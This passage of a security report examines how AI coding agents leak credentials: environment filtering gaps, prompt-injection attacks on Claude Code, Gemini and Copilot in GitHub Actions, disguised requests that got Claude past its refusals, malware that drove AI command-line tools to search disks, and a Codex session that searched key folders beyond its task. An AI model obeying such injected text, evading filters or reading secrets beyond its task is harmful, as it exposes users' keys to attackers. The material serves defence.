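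grith calls it a "smoking gun" that all 707 directories in the log had a word such as "secret", "token" or "credential" in their paths. But its software logged only the operations that triggered one of its filters, and those filters look for such words. An ordinary search of the whole disk would have produced the same kind of log, as grith partly concedes. The details fit an ordinary search rather well. grith allowed 2,063 of the 2,090 operations because they were harmless matches on the word "token", many of them in files left over from compiling software. GnuPG's `private-keys-v1.d`, one of the most alarming entries, is a folder, and any program that searches a disk opens each folder to list what is inside.

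grith says that Codex did the searching with code inside its own process, without starting a separate search program. Its evidence is that the log contains no record of one starting. But grith discovered during the same investigation that its software was failing to record some of the programs that Codex started, and a `find` command was in fact running under Codex when grith listed the processes. So it's hard to say what did the searching, let alone why.

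grith did rule out a separate piece of malware, because its software can only see the process it launched and that process's descendants. It found no sign of prompt injection or of a compromised package either, though it accepts that it can't exclude them. If neither was involved, a developer asked for help with one bug, and the agent's search reached most of the places where he kept credentials. This is a problem even if the agent was only looking for a file with its notes. Once a search has opened a key file, the key can end up in the model's context and from there in a log, a commit or a request to another service.

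Such attempts are a small part of what agents do. Grith's *98% of What Claude Code Does, I Never See* covers 120 Claude Code sessions. In the median session, the software held 0.27% of actions for a person to decide on. The held actions included attempts to read the Amazon and SSH key folders and a project's `.env` file. Some of the paths match those in the Codex case, which suggests that both datasets come from the same developer's machine.

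### What one machine can show

The March trace is a single example, but it is enough to show that an ordinary Ubuntu desktop let an agent, or something the agent started, open the environment of every program the user was running.

The trace doesn't show that Codex is safer than Claude Code. The zero in Codex's column means only that Codex opened none of these files while it edited one route, and the kernel might not have refused it if it had tried. On the same kind of machine, a later version of Codex searched the user's key folders. The trace also doesn't give a typical figure for Claude Code, because the number of files it opened depended on how many programs the developer was running, and the scan itself may have depended on his plugins.

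A better test would not be difficult. A tester could create a new user account with no plugins, start a few programs with fake tokens in their environments, and run current versions of several agents on the same task. The tester should record each call that reads data, along with the PID and name of the program that made it. Searching the agents' transcripts and network requests for the fake tokens would then show whether an agent had done anything with the variables it could reach.

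## Two attacks on filtered environments in GitHub Actions

Environment filtering removes secrets from an agent's child processes but not from the agent itself, which needs at least a key for its language model. In spring 2026, researchers extracted credentials from two agents in GitHub Actions despite these filters. One attack used a filtered child process to read the environments of unfiltered processes on the same machine. The other used a tool that runs inside the agent's process, where the filter has no effect.

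### What the filters cover

| Filter | Processes it covers | Variables it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` | Shell commands, hooks and local MCP servers | Anthropic and cloud credentials, others that Claude Code recognises, and credentials inside package registry addresses |
| Claude Code, `sandbox.credentials` | Shell commands in the sandbox | Only those the user lists |
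| Codex, `shell_environment_policy` | Commands that Codex starts (MCP servers have separate settings) | Names containing KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, plus any patterns the user adds |
| Copilot agent's built-in filter | Shell commands | A fixed list of sensitive variables |

On a developer's machine, Claude Code's filter is off until the developer sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` to 1. Anthropic says it removes credentials from the environments of shell commands, local MCP servers and hooks, which are commands the user has set to run at certain points in a session. On Linux, it also runs shell commands in a separate PID namespace, which prevents a child process with a filtered environment from reading the token from its parent's environment. But if a test server hangs, the namespace also prevents the agent from finding it in a process list or stopping it.

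Anthropic mentions the namespace only for shell commands. Hooks and MCP servers apparently start with clean environments but run outside the namespace, so a compromised MCP server could still open the agent's `environ` file. The filter may also miss some credentials. Soldani says it leaves GitHub tokens in place.

In GitHub Actions, Anthropic's action turns the filter on automatically if the workflow uses `allowed_non_write_users`, which lets people without write access to the repository trigger the agent. In other workflows, the filter is off by default. This leaves out the common case where a maintainer with write access asks Claude to investigate an issue that a stranger wrote. The stranger's text then reaches an agent whose child processes hold its credentials.

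Claude Code's `sandbox.credentials` setting applies only to shell commands in the sandbox. The user lists files and variables, and Claude Code blocks the files and unsets the variables before each sandboxed command runs. Anthropic provides no built-in list, so sandboxed commands still receive any variable the user forgets to list. Any settings file can add a variable to the list and no other settings file can remove it, so a company can impose a list on all its developers. The user can also mask a variable instead of unsetting it. The command then receives a placeholder, which a proxy outside the sandbox replaces with the real value.

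These protections don't apply to commands run outside the sandbox. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, in some modes without asking the user. A command that failed because its token was missing could then succeed with the token in its environment, unless the other filter is also on. Users can turn these retries off.

Codex builds a child process's environment in stages, which OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists as separate settings. The user chooses whether the child starts with all of the agent's variables, a core set or none. Codex then filters variables by name, unless the user turns this off. Further settings remove variables that match a pattern, keep only those that match a pattern, or add fixed values. The reference gives no defaults for these settings, so a cautious user would set them explicitly.

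A variable's name doesn't always show whether its value is secret. Codex's rule removes `GITHUB_TOKEN` but keeps `DATABASE_URL`, which often contains a password. A list of variables to keep is safer than a list to remove, because new secrets are then excluded unless someone adds them to the list. Codex's `allow_login_shell` setting can also stop it from using the login shells that reload keys from the user's profile. Whether a child process can open Codex's own `environ` file depends on how Codex sandboxes the command, not on these settings.

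GitHub's Copilot agent takes an issue and proposes a code change. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, studied the agent's compressed source code and found a filter that removes a list of environment variables from the shell commands Copilot runs. Copilot's main process and its MCP server still keep their full environments.

### Comment and Control

Guan published his attack on 15 April 2026, in a post that ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces. He first found the weakness in Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's action for checking pull requests, and then tested other agents with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The attack's name, "Comment and Control", plays on "command and control", the channel an attacker uses to direct hacked machines. Here the channel is GitHub. The attacker writes text there, and the agent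 reads it, runs commands and posts the results where the attacker can collect them.

| | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | Copilot agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker writes | Title of a pull request | Title of an issue and comments on it | Hidden text in an issue |
| What starts the agent | The new pull request | The new issue or comment | Someone assigns the issue to Copilot |
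| Where the credentials appear | Comment on the pull request, and the job's log | Comment on the issue | File in a new pull request |
| Credentials exposed | Anthropic API key and the job's GitHub token | Gemini API key | The job's GitHub token, a personal access token for GitHub, a token for Copilot's API and a one-time value for the job |
| Bounty | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |

Claude Code Security Review passed every environment variable to the agent unfiltered. It also copied the pull request's title straight into the model's prompt and set no limits on the agent's tools. Instructions injected through the title made Claude list the running processes with their environments. Claude returned the list as a "security finding", and the action posted it under the pull request. Leaking the list through the workflow log would be less noticeable, because maintainers rarely read the log.

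Google's Gemini CLI Action put an issue's title, text and comments into the prompt. A malicious title, followed by comments that reinforced it, led the agent to publish its own API key.

GitHub had protected Copilot better. Besides the filter, it had a scanner that checks each commit for credentials before Copilot uploads it, and a firewall that limits which sites Copilot can contact. Guan got past all three. He put his instructions in an HTML comment, which Copilot reads but GitHub does not display, so whoever assigned the issue to Copilot would have seen only a harmless request for debugging help.

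The hidden text told Copilot to run a standard command that lists processes and can include their environments. The shell's environment contained no credentials, but the command also opened `/proc/PID/environ` for every other process. The kernel allowed it to read those files for Copilot's main process and MCP server, presumably because all of them ran under the same user. Copilot saved the list in encoded form, so the scanner found nothing that looked like a token. Copilot then committed the file and uploaded it to GitHub. The firewall has to allow uploads to GitHub because Copilot delivers all its work there.

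The four credentials that Guan shows came from the MCP server's environment, so emptying the main process's environment would not have protected them. To prevent this attack, GitHub would have had to filter the environment of every process visible to the shell, or hide those processes from it. A separate PID namespace with its own `/proc`, like the one in Claude Code's filter, would have hidden them.

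The vendors disagreed about how serious this was. Anthropic rated the flaw in its action 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws. The company blocked the process-listing command and added a warning to the documentation, but said that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan rightly objects that blocking one command by name achieves little, because other commands can read the same files. He recommends that maintainers list the few tools an agent may use and block all others.

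GitHub first closed Guan's report, calling the exposure a known issue that "does not present a significant security risk". Guan replied with the filter's code, arguing that GitHub had designed Copilot to prevent this exposure. GitHub then reopened the report and paid him, but it still described the exposure as "a known consequence of the current runtime design" that it was looking for ways to restrict. Guan's argument is stronger, because GitHub would not have needed to remove the credentials from the shell if they were safe to expose.

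According to VibecodedThis' *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*, all three companies paid bounties, but none published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, the public identifier for a software flaw. A maintainer who relies on security alerts to decide when to update would probably not have heard of the problem.

The Claude Code attack has a narrower reach than the others. By default, GitHub does not give secrets to workflows triggered by pull requests from forks, which are outsiders' copies of the repository, so the attack works only where maintainers have changed this default, as some do. The default does not cover workflows triggered by issues, which anyone can open on most public repositories. Guan's results come from demonstrations, and he does not estimate how many repositories were exposed.

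### Claude Code's file-reading tool

In June 2026, Microsoft described an attack on an agent with stronger protection, Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Code GitHub Action. Its researchers set up a lab workflow that users without write access could trigger, which turned on Claude Code's filter. Shell commands ran without the credentials, inside a sandbox that the program Bubblewrap built from Linux namespaces. The method that worked on Copilot should have failed here, because a process list made inside the sandbox would not have included the agent.

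But Claude Code can open a file without a shell, using its Read tool, which runs inside Claude Code's own process. Since the tool starts no child process, neither the filter nor the sandbox applies to it. According to a University of Vermont guide, Claude Code's permission rules govern the file tools, while the operating system's sandbox governs shell commands, and a control on one route to a file does not automatically cover the other.

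Microsoft's researchers used the Read tool to open `/proc/self/environ`. On Linux, `/proc/self` points to the directory of whichever process opens it. A shell command that opens the file gets its own filtered environment, while the Read tool gets the agent's environment, which in the test included the `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`. The kernel allows this because the process is reading its own environment, so isolating the shell does not prevent it.

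Two other defences might have stopped the key from leaking. Claude is likely to refuse to publish a credential, and GitHub hides text in logs and comments that matches known credential formats. Microsoft's injected text got past both by disguising the purpose of the task and having Claude alter the key before printing it. The key could then leave through a web request, a comment or the job's log, depending on the workflow. Anyone can read a public repository's workflow files, so an attacker can work out in advance which of these routes is available.

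To find the flaw, Microsoft's researchers first gained control of a shell on the runner and had an AI model look for weaknesses from there. An hour of automated analysis found nothing. They then gave the model the action's source code and the software library behind it, and found the attack by directing the model and checking its results. One hour is a short test, but the failure fits the design because the filter worked inside the shell, and the gap was in a part of the program that the shell could not reach.

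Microsoft reported the flaw to Anthropic on 29 April 2026. Anthropic mitigated it on 5 May, in Claude Code 2.1.128, by making the Read tool always refuse to open some sensitive files in `/proc`. This closes the route Microsoft used but leaves the key in the agent's environment. Any other current or future tool that runs in the agent's process and can open files needs the same restriction.

In another attack, RyotaK, a researcher at the Japanese security company GMO Flatt Security, wrote an issue that looked like an error message with recovery steps. Claude followed the steps, read `/proc/self/environ` despite built-in guards, and posted the values to the issue, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*. RyotaK could trigger the agent without write access because the action trusted any account whose name ended in "[bot]", according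 to The Hacker News (2026). It did so on the assumption that only administrators install such accounts, but anyone can register one. Anthropic rated these flaws 7.8 and paid a bounty.

RyotaK's attack also shows a weakness in the rule for turning on the filter. Anthropic currently says the filter starts automatically only when a maintainer deliberately opens the agent to outsiders, so a workflow that let an outsider in by mistake would have run without it.

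RyotaK's work also suggests that Microsoft's lab conditions were realistic. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's own example workflow for sorting issues let anyone trigger the agent. Anthropic's documentation called the setting risky, but many projects copied the example. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) notes that attackers had already exploited variants of these configuration mistakes before it was published. Microsoft began its research after seeing injected instructions in public repositories that used several vendors' agents.

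### Novee's findings

In late July 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security disclosed related flaws in agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and he showed the full attacks at the Black Hat conference in August. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes the pattern they share, in which one part of the product marks something as safe and a later part with more authority relies on that mark. A filtered environment can be one of these marks. Meged showed that Google's `run-gemini-cli` action removed the GitHub token and the Gemini key from the agent's process but left them in its parent process, which was in the same PID namespace. The agent could read them there, much as Copilot's shell had read the MCP server's credentials.

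The CVEs linked to Novee's work cover other steps in such attacks. CVE-2026-12537 affects Gemini CLI before version 0.39.1 and Google's action before 0.1.22. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537*, a malicious settings file could run code on the host before the sandbox started. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) credits Meged and Devansh Batham. Google's advisory, in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), gives a severity score of 10.0 under CVSS 3.1, while INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) lists 7.8 under version 3 and 10.0 under version 4.

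CVE-2026-54316 could let an attacker extract a secret after the agent had read it. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages pre-approved every page on Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models. Hugging Face counts certain requests as downloads, so an attacker could have the agent encode data in the pattern of its requests, as MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) describes. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) rates the flaw 6.0, or medium. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163. A firewall that allows only well-known sites would not have blocked these requests if Hugging Face was among them.

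In OpenAI's case, the attack passed from one agent run to another. A workflow that looked for duplicate issues ran Codex twice in the same folder. The first run read the stranger's issue and had no GitHub token. The second run had the token and took instructions from a file in the folder, and the first run could write to that file. OpenAI separated the two runs and their folders. Withholding a credential from an agent protects the credential only if the agent cannot influence another process that has it.

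### What filtering still does well

Filtering still prevents accidental leaks from child processes with almost no overhead, and it makes deliberate theft harder. Without the filter, Guan could have had Copilot simply print the shell's own variables. In Microsoft's test, filtering combined with a separate PID namespace kept the key out of the shell altogether, so the attack had to use a different tool. A maintainer who runs an agent on text from strangers should leave the filter on and check that the namespace is on as well.

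Filtering causes problems when a child process needs a credential. Claude Code's filter removes the credentials in package registry addresses, so a command that installs a company's private packages may fail. The developer then has to add an exception or turn the filter off, and each exception exposes the token again to a process that runs code no one has reviewed.

The model's API key is harder to protect. It was the credential Microsoft obtained, and one of those Guan took from Claude Code and Gemini. An agent that calls its model directly needs this key, so filtering the environments of its child processes cannot remove it from the agent's own process. The key has to be held in a process that the agent cannot read, as in GitHub's later design, which runs the agent in a container without the key.

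### The Rule of Two and its cost

Microsoft advises maintainers to follow the "Agents Rule of Two". An AI workflow should never combine all of these abilities:

- reading untrusted input, such as issues and pull requests
- using secrets or sensitive systems
- changing things or communicating with the outside

Any two of these abilities are acceptable together. The rule is attractive because it does not depend on the model recognising an attack. Hostile text can't make an agent leak secrets if the agent has none or has no way to send them out. All three agents in Comment and Control had every ability on the list.

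But many useful agents need all three. For example, an agent that labels new issues on a public project has to read what strangers write. It also needs a GitHub token to apply a label, and applying the label changes the issue. If the maintainer lets it read only issues from trusted colleagues, it misses most of the issues it was meant to sort.

A better solution is to split the work between the agent and an ordinary program. The agent, which has no GitHub token, reads the issue and proposes a label. The program, which has the token, checks that the label is on a list of permitted labels and applies it, but never follows instructions in the issue. This takes more effort to build and maintain than a single job, but the check is simple and the worst an attacker can achieve is a wrong label. The agent must also be unable to read its model key, or it still has access to a secret.

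Division works less well for an agent that writes code. A bug fix cannot be checked against a short list of permitted answers, so a person has to review it. In the Copilot attack, the person who assigned the issue could not see the malicious part, and the credentials were already in the pull request by the time anyone could review it. The maintainer would need to approve the change before the agent publishes anything, which removes much of the convenience of an agent that works unattended.

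It's also hard to be sure that an agent cannot communicate. Few maintainers would think of a download counter as a way to send data. In RyotaK's research, Claude's summaries appeared on a public page of the workflow run, and in Guan's attack the credentials also reached the job's log. If a maintainer removes the agent's network access and its permission to comment, the agent may still be able to send data through a public log.

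Untrusted input is just as hard to exclude. An agent that works only on requests from maintainers still reads the project's dependencies and their documentation, which outsiders wrote. If it also has a token and can push code, it has all three abilities, even though no stranger can trigger it. A maintainer who applies the rule strictly would have to treat most coding agents as readers of untrusted text and let them have either secrets or the ability to act, but not both.

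For workflows that cannot meet the rule, Microsoft suggests limiting the damage by giving each workflow its own key with the fewest permissions it needs, and watching for use from new addresses or sudden increases in traffic. The maintainer can then revoke a leaked key without stopping every other workflow. Microsoft also recommends telling the agent in its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each task, that issues and comments are data and never instructions. Microsoft presents this as a way to block simple attacks. A maintainer should not expect it to do more, because in Microsoft's own test a single well-disguised request overcame Claude's tendency to refuse to reveal credentials.

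## Malicious packages that collect credentials

In the GitHub Actions attacks, outsiders manipulated agents into revealing their own credentials. A malicious package can take the same credentials without going through a language model. When a developer or her agent installs a package, the package's code usually runs under her UID, so it can access her files and other programs just as the agent can.

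### How the attacker reached Nx

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects, with about 6 million installs a week. On 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of it on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* and the maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), explain how.

The attacker first needed the team's npm token. On 21 August the maintainers had added a workflow that checked pull request titles. It inserted each title into a shell command, so any commands in the title would run on the runner. It also used a trigger that gives outsiders' pull requests the permissions of the main repository. The maintainers removed the workflow from the main branch the next day, but copies remained on older branches. They believe the attacker opened a pull request against one of these branches on 24 August.

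The maintainers had not expected the workflow to expose any secrets because it had no npm token, but it had a GitHub token that could write to the repository. The attacker used the GitHub token to start the publishing workflow with altered code, which sent the npm token to an outside address. OpenAI's duplicate-issue workflow had a similar weakness, because a job without a credential could influence a job that had one.

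The attacker could use the npm token to publish from anywhere. Genuine Nx releases carried provenance, a signed record of the workflow that built them. The malicious versions had none, and the team later concluded from this that they had not come from its own build system. But npm does not require provenance to install a package, so users could still install the malicious versions.

### What the install script took

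An npm package can include a script that runs automatically during installation. In the malicious versions of Nx, this script searched the disk for text files and credentials. It also took the environment variables and the victim's GitHub and npm tokens, according to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*. The script then used GitHub's command-line tool, already logged in as the victim, to create a public repository in the victim's account and upload the encoded data there. It also edited the victim's shell startup files so that each new terminal would try to shut down the computer.

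Some victims did not use Nx in any of their projects. Nx Console, an extension for the VS Code editor, installed the latest version of Nx just to check its version number, so opening the editor was enough to run the script. The maintainers say that other programs, including AI agents, may also install a package without the user asking.

Strumpflohner says the malicious packages were available for four hours. That matches the advisory's timeline for Nx itself, but npm did not remove two related packages until the next morning, almost twelve hours after the attacker published them.

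The script also tried to use the victim's AI tools to search for data. In *s1ngularity*, Kurmi (2025) calls this the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools in this way. The script looked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and started them with their permission prompts turned off. It prompted them to search the disk and list interesting files, which the script would then upload. Wiz found three versions of the prompt. One targeted cryptocurrency wallets and keys, another presented the search as an authorised security test, and a third targeted configuration files.

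Wiz and GitGuardian (2025), a company that detects leaked secrets, both analysed the uploaded data. Their counts differ, partly because they had different samples.

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of the first leak | More than 1,700 users | 1,079 repositories with at least one secret |
| Different secrets in it | More than 2,000 | 2,349, about half of them still valid |
| Victims with an AI command-line tool | About 50% | 33% |
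| How often the AI search worked | In under a quarter of cases | 95 of 366 systems produced the file list |
| Private repositories later made public | More than 6,700 | 10,767 |

The last row describes a second phase, in which the attacker used stolen GitHub tokens to publish the victims' private repositories. GitGuardian found another 82,901 secrets in those repositories, of which 11,168 were valid. This phase probably did more damage than the first, and it depended on tokens that could access every repository their owners could.

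The AI search contributed little. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files the search produced. The tool often searched only Nx's own folder, and almost a quarter of Gemini's runs failed because Gemini could not leave its working directory by default. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and mentioning security testing seems to have made refusals more likely. These refusals helped, but the ordinary part of the script could already collect the variables and tokens without using a model. The attacker also rewrote the prompt twice in one evening.

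### What a cleaned environment would have changed

If an agent with environment filtering had installed the malicious version of Nx, the script would have found no tokens in its own environment. Neither the maintainers nor Wiz describes the script reading the environments of other processes, and one version of its AI prompt included an instruction to skip `/proc`. GitGuardian also found that 85% of the infected systems ran macOS, which has no `/proc`. So filtering would have kept some secrets out of this leak.

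Filtering the agent's environment variables would not have protected the files on disk or the login of GitHub's command-line tool. Those probably accounted for much of the damage, since the script could not upload anything without a working GitHub login. The filter also covers only processes that the agent starts. An install started from the developer's own terminal, or from an editor extension, inherits the environment of that terminal or editor.

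On Linux, a slightly more thorough script could also have opened the agent's `environ` file, since it would have had the same UID as the agent. The Nx attacker apparently left this step out because there was plenty to steal without it.

### Secrets in the runner's memory

In March 2025, five months before the Nx compromise, attackers took secrets from a place that environment filtering does not cover. They altered `tj-actions/changed-files`, a reusable component that many GitHub Actions workflows use to list the files a change affects. They moved its version labels to malicious code, so workflows that asked for an old, trusted version ran that code instead.

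The malicious code looked for the runner's worker process, which manages the steps of a job. This process holds the job's secrets because it has to pass them to the right steps and mask them in the log. The code searched the process's memory for secrets and wrote those it found to the job's log, encoded so that GitHub's log filter would not recognise them. On a public repository, anyone could then read the log.

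Giving the file-listing step a clean environment would not have protected the secrets meant for a later step, because the malicious code could read them from the worker's memory. The kernel restricts reading another process's memory more tightly than reading its environment, but GitHub's hosted runners let any step become root without a password, and the malicious code did so. Running the worker under a separate user would therefore not have protected it either.

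Wiz considers the tj-actions attack something of a near miss compared with Nx. It was noisy, people noticed it quickly, and the attackers did not get the secrets in private repositories' logs. Nx was worse because its script uploaded the secrets to public repositories.

Attackers have since used tokens stolen from memory to publish packages. In an attack on TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries, they used a pull request to plant malicious code in the project's build cache, which stores files for reuse by later jobs. Eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated change, and the release workflow loaded the code from the cache. Akamai reports that the code took tokens from the runner's memory and exchanged them for npm publishing credentials, so it did not need to steal an npm token. The Nx team stopped storing an npm token for its releases after August 2025. This change would have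 prevented the theft the team suffered, but it does not help much if malicious code is already running inside the release job.

### The npm worms of 2026

Shai-Hulud is a family of worms, which are malware that spreads by itself. The worms steal a developer's publishing credentials and use them to put malicious code into the packages she maintains, which then infect other developers. The first worm appeared three weeks after the Nx compromise, and its attackers got in with tokens that victims of the Nx leak had not replaced, according to Datadog Security Labs.

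A much larger wave, ChainDrop, began on 4 August 2026. Microsoft counted more than 400 affected npm packages from unrelated publishers. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reports that the attack started with one maintainer's GitHub account. The attackers added malicious files to the project's main branch and immediately made a release. The project's real workflow built the malicious versions, so unlike the Nx ones, they had valid provenance, which shows where a package came from but can't show that its code is safe.

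ChainDrop collects tokens for npm, GitHub, Slack and several cloud services, and scans the file system for more. *The worm you catch by opening a file* (Heaton, 2026) adds that ChainDrop searches environment variables and the computer's live memory. It is therefore much closer than the Nx script to malware that would defeat a filtered environment. The Hacker News (2026), in *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations*, describes GitGuardian's finding that the worm's August variant checked 469 places, including the configuration of AI tools, up from 189 for earlier variants.

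In October the same family of worms reached the npm package of Tensorlake, a company that provides sandboxes and other cloud services. The malicious version, 0.5.144, ran before installation had finished. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) covers two features that make it harder to remove:

- The worm writes a Claude Code settings file and a VS Code task file into every repository it can reach. It then runs again when someone opens the project in either program, even if they have deleted the package.
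- On Windows, a monitor repeatedly checks whether the stolen GitHub token still works. If the victim revokes the token, the monitor runs further code from the attacker, which probably destroys data.

The monitor makes it risky to revoke a stolen token at once, which is the standard advice. A victim should probably take the infected machine offline and revoke the token from another one.

On 29 October, after the Tensorlake case, dasTECHNO's *npm-Wurm testmetest* (2026) described a smaller worm that starts through Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor or VS Code.

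Developers can tell npm not to run install scripts, which would have stopped the Nx script. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't stop malicious code that runs when a program loads a package. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) found malicious packages from the AsyncAPI project that delivered their payload this way. A coding agent that installs a package usually runs the project's tests soon afterwards, and the tests load the package.

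### Infostealers that look for AI tools

An infostealer is malware that collects passwords, keys and similar data from a computer and sends them to an attacker. Aoki, an infostealer that researchers first saw in 2026, originally targeted mainly browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers. On 15 October 2026, the security company Symantec reported that newer versions also collect credentials from AI coding assistants (Coker, 2026, *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials*).

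| Malware | What it takes from AI tools |
|---|---|
| Tensorlake worm | Configuration and MCP files of Claude, Cursor, Kiro, Windsurf and Zed |
| Aoki | Claude's `.claude.json` file; Codex's `config.toml` and `.env` files; cookies from ChatGPT and Claude's desktop app; tokens for GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Gemini, JetBrains AI Assistant and Kiro |
| Djinn Stealer (macOS) | Data from Claude, Codex, Gemini, Cline, OpenCode and Kilo |

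The entry for Djinn Stealer comes from the antivirus company Gen Digital, which names several other infostealers that now collect data from AI agents and says that another starts doing so almost every day.

Symantec explains that a stolen AI key is easy to turn into money. A thief can resell it or run up usage on the victim's account. The key can also give the thief access to repositories and cloud services connected to the account.

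Almost everything in the table is a file or a stored login, so a developer who moves a key from her shell's environment to her agent's configuration file has put it where these programs look first.

An agent can also bring in malware. Field Effect, a security company, detected an infostealer called AMOS that arrived through a Cursor agent session. AMOS collected credentials, SSH keys and wallet data, and uploaded them less than two minutes after the first malicious download. A token that expires after an hour would still have been valid at that point.

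### Another user or another machine

Malicious code that runs under the same user can look for a token in many places, so hiding the token from one process gives little protection. ChainDrop's long list of places to search suggests that its developers expect some of them to be empty.

Putting the token under a different user blocks most of these routes, unless the malicious code can become root, as it did on the runners in the tj-actions attack. To be safe in that attack, the secret would have had to be on another machine, or in another job that the malicious code could not start.

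*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a design that assumes malicious code, such as a package's install script, may run with the agent's own privileges. The agent's keys stay in secure hardware, and a separate program outside the agent's user account signs requests with them. A malicious package could not copy a key, and the program would reject its signing requests because it signs only for processes it launched and their descendants.

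That check works against a package the developer installs in another terminal. It looks weaker against one the agent installs, because the package's script would be a descendant process of the agent and appear to belong to it. Ganesan's other safeguards would then have to limit the harm. A person sets in advance which services and actions the agent may use, and approves each high-risk action, possibly on a different device. Ganesan has not yet fully implemented the design, which does not cover an attacker with administrator rights.

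Even so, a package in that position could do far less than the Nx script did. It could misuse the agent's access only within those limits and only while it was running on the machine, whereas the Nx attacker could use the stolen tokens from any computer until someone revoked them.

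## Keys left in configuration files and agent records

Infostealers search the settings of AI tools because developers keep keys there, often following the tools' setup guides. Many MCP servers need a key for the service they connect to, and the usual way of supplying it leaves one copy on disk and another in a process environment. Agents also save commands and shell variables, and these records can contain secrets that nobody meant to keep.

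### How a local MCP server gets its key

Suppose the MCP server that searches the company's documentation needs an API key. The developer adds an entry to her agent's MCP configuration file. The entry contains the command that starts the server and a list of environment variables, one of which holds the key. When the agent starts, it launches the server as a child process with those variables in its environment.

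The key is now in the file and in the server's environment, which her other processes can normally read through `/proc`. Filtering can't remove the key from the server's environment, because the server needs it. When the server stops, its environment disappears, but the key stays in the file.

Trail of Bits, a security company, found in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) that most MCP servers take credentials from environment variables or command-line arguments, often supplied from a configuration file that the AI application manages. The official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab all worked this way. On Linux, command-line arguments are less safe than environment variables because other users can read them by default.

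According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps the settings for a developer's personal servers in `~/.claude.json` and those for a project's shared servers in `.mcp.json`. Teams normally commit the shared file, so a key written into it reaches everyone who can read the repository. The file can instead name an environment variable, which each developer sets to her own key. This keeps the key out of the repository but may put it back in her shell's environment.

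The personal file is less likely to end up in a repository. However, Claude Code keeps the five most recent timestamped backups of its configuration files, so a key can remain in a backup after the developer removes it from the current file.

### OAuth for remote servers

A remote MCP server runs on another computer, and the agent reaches it over the web. MCP's authorization rules for such servers use OAuth, so the developer doesn't have to paste a key into a file:

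1. The agent sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and tells the agent where to find the authorization server, the service that issues its tokens.
2. The agent opens a login page in the browser. The developer signs in and approves the access that the agent has requested.
3. The authorization server returns a one-time code, which the agent exchanges for an access token meant for that MCP server only.
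4. The agent attaches the token to each request. When the token expires, the agent may be able to get a new one with a refresh token, a second credential that exists for this purpose.

The MCP server may need its own key for the service behind it, but that key can stay on the server's machine. A program on the developer's laptop can then steal only the agent's tokens, which usually have a limited scope and lifetime.

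The agent still has to store those tokens somewhere. Ganesan points out that MCP's rules provide for scopes and expiry, but that the tokens are bearer tokens by default and the rules do not specify where the client should keep its keys. Moving to OAuth can therefore replace a static key in a configuration file with a refresh token in another file.

These rules do not cover local servers that communicate with the agent through standard input and output. Under MCP, those servers are meant to take their credentials from the environment. Trail of Bits also notes that many services do not support OAuth, so developers have to use an API key regardless of what the MCP server's authors prefer.

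### How many servers use static keys

In *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) tried to measure this for Astrix, which sells products for managing agents' credentials. He collected 5,205 GitHub repositories that appeared to contain MCP servers and had a language model read each one's README, the file that introduces a project and explains how to set it up.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
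| Servers that require credentials | 88% |
| Servers that use static API keys or personal access tokens | 53% |
| Servers that use OAuth | 8.5% |
| Servers that mention credentials of an unknown type | 26.4% |
| API keys that servers take from environment variables | 79% |

These percentages seem to describe roughly 3,600 servers, not the 5,205 people often quote, because about 30% of the repositories turned out not to contain a real server. Skverer favoured repositories with many stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, so the results may not hold for obscure servers.

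The large unknown group is a bigger problem. Skverer suspects that the model couldn't reliably identify the type of credential, and he also doubts that it correctly determined whether a server needs one at all. The main result still holds, because even if every server in the unknown group used OAuth, OAuth's share would rise only to about 35%, well below the 53% for static keys.

A README shows how its authors expect people to supply a key, but not what users do, what their keys permit or how often they replace them. The study also dates from October 2025, and OAuth may have become more common since.

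Astrix released a free wrapper program with the study. The wrapper fetches a key from a vault, a service that stores secrets centrally, and starts the MCP server with the key in its environment. This removes the copy on disk, which developers commit by accident and infostealers look for. On Linux, the key is still in the server's `environ` file, so Skverer's claim that it ensures no exposed secrets exist on the machine is too strong.

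### MCP keys on public GitHub

GitGuardian searches public GitHub for leaked secrets and sells software that detects them. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files during 2025. The company confirmed that 2,117 of these, or 8.8%, worked when it found them.

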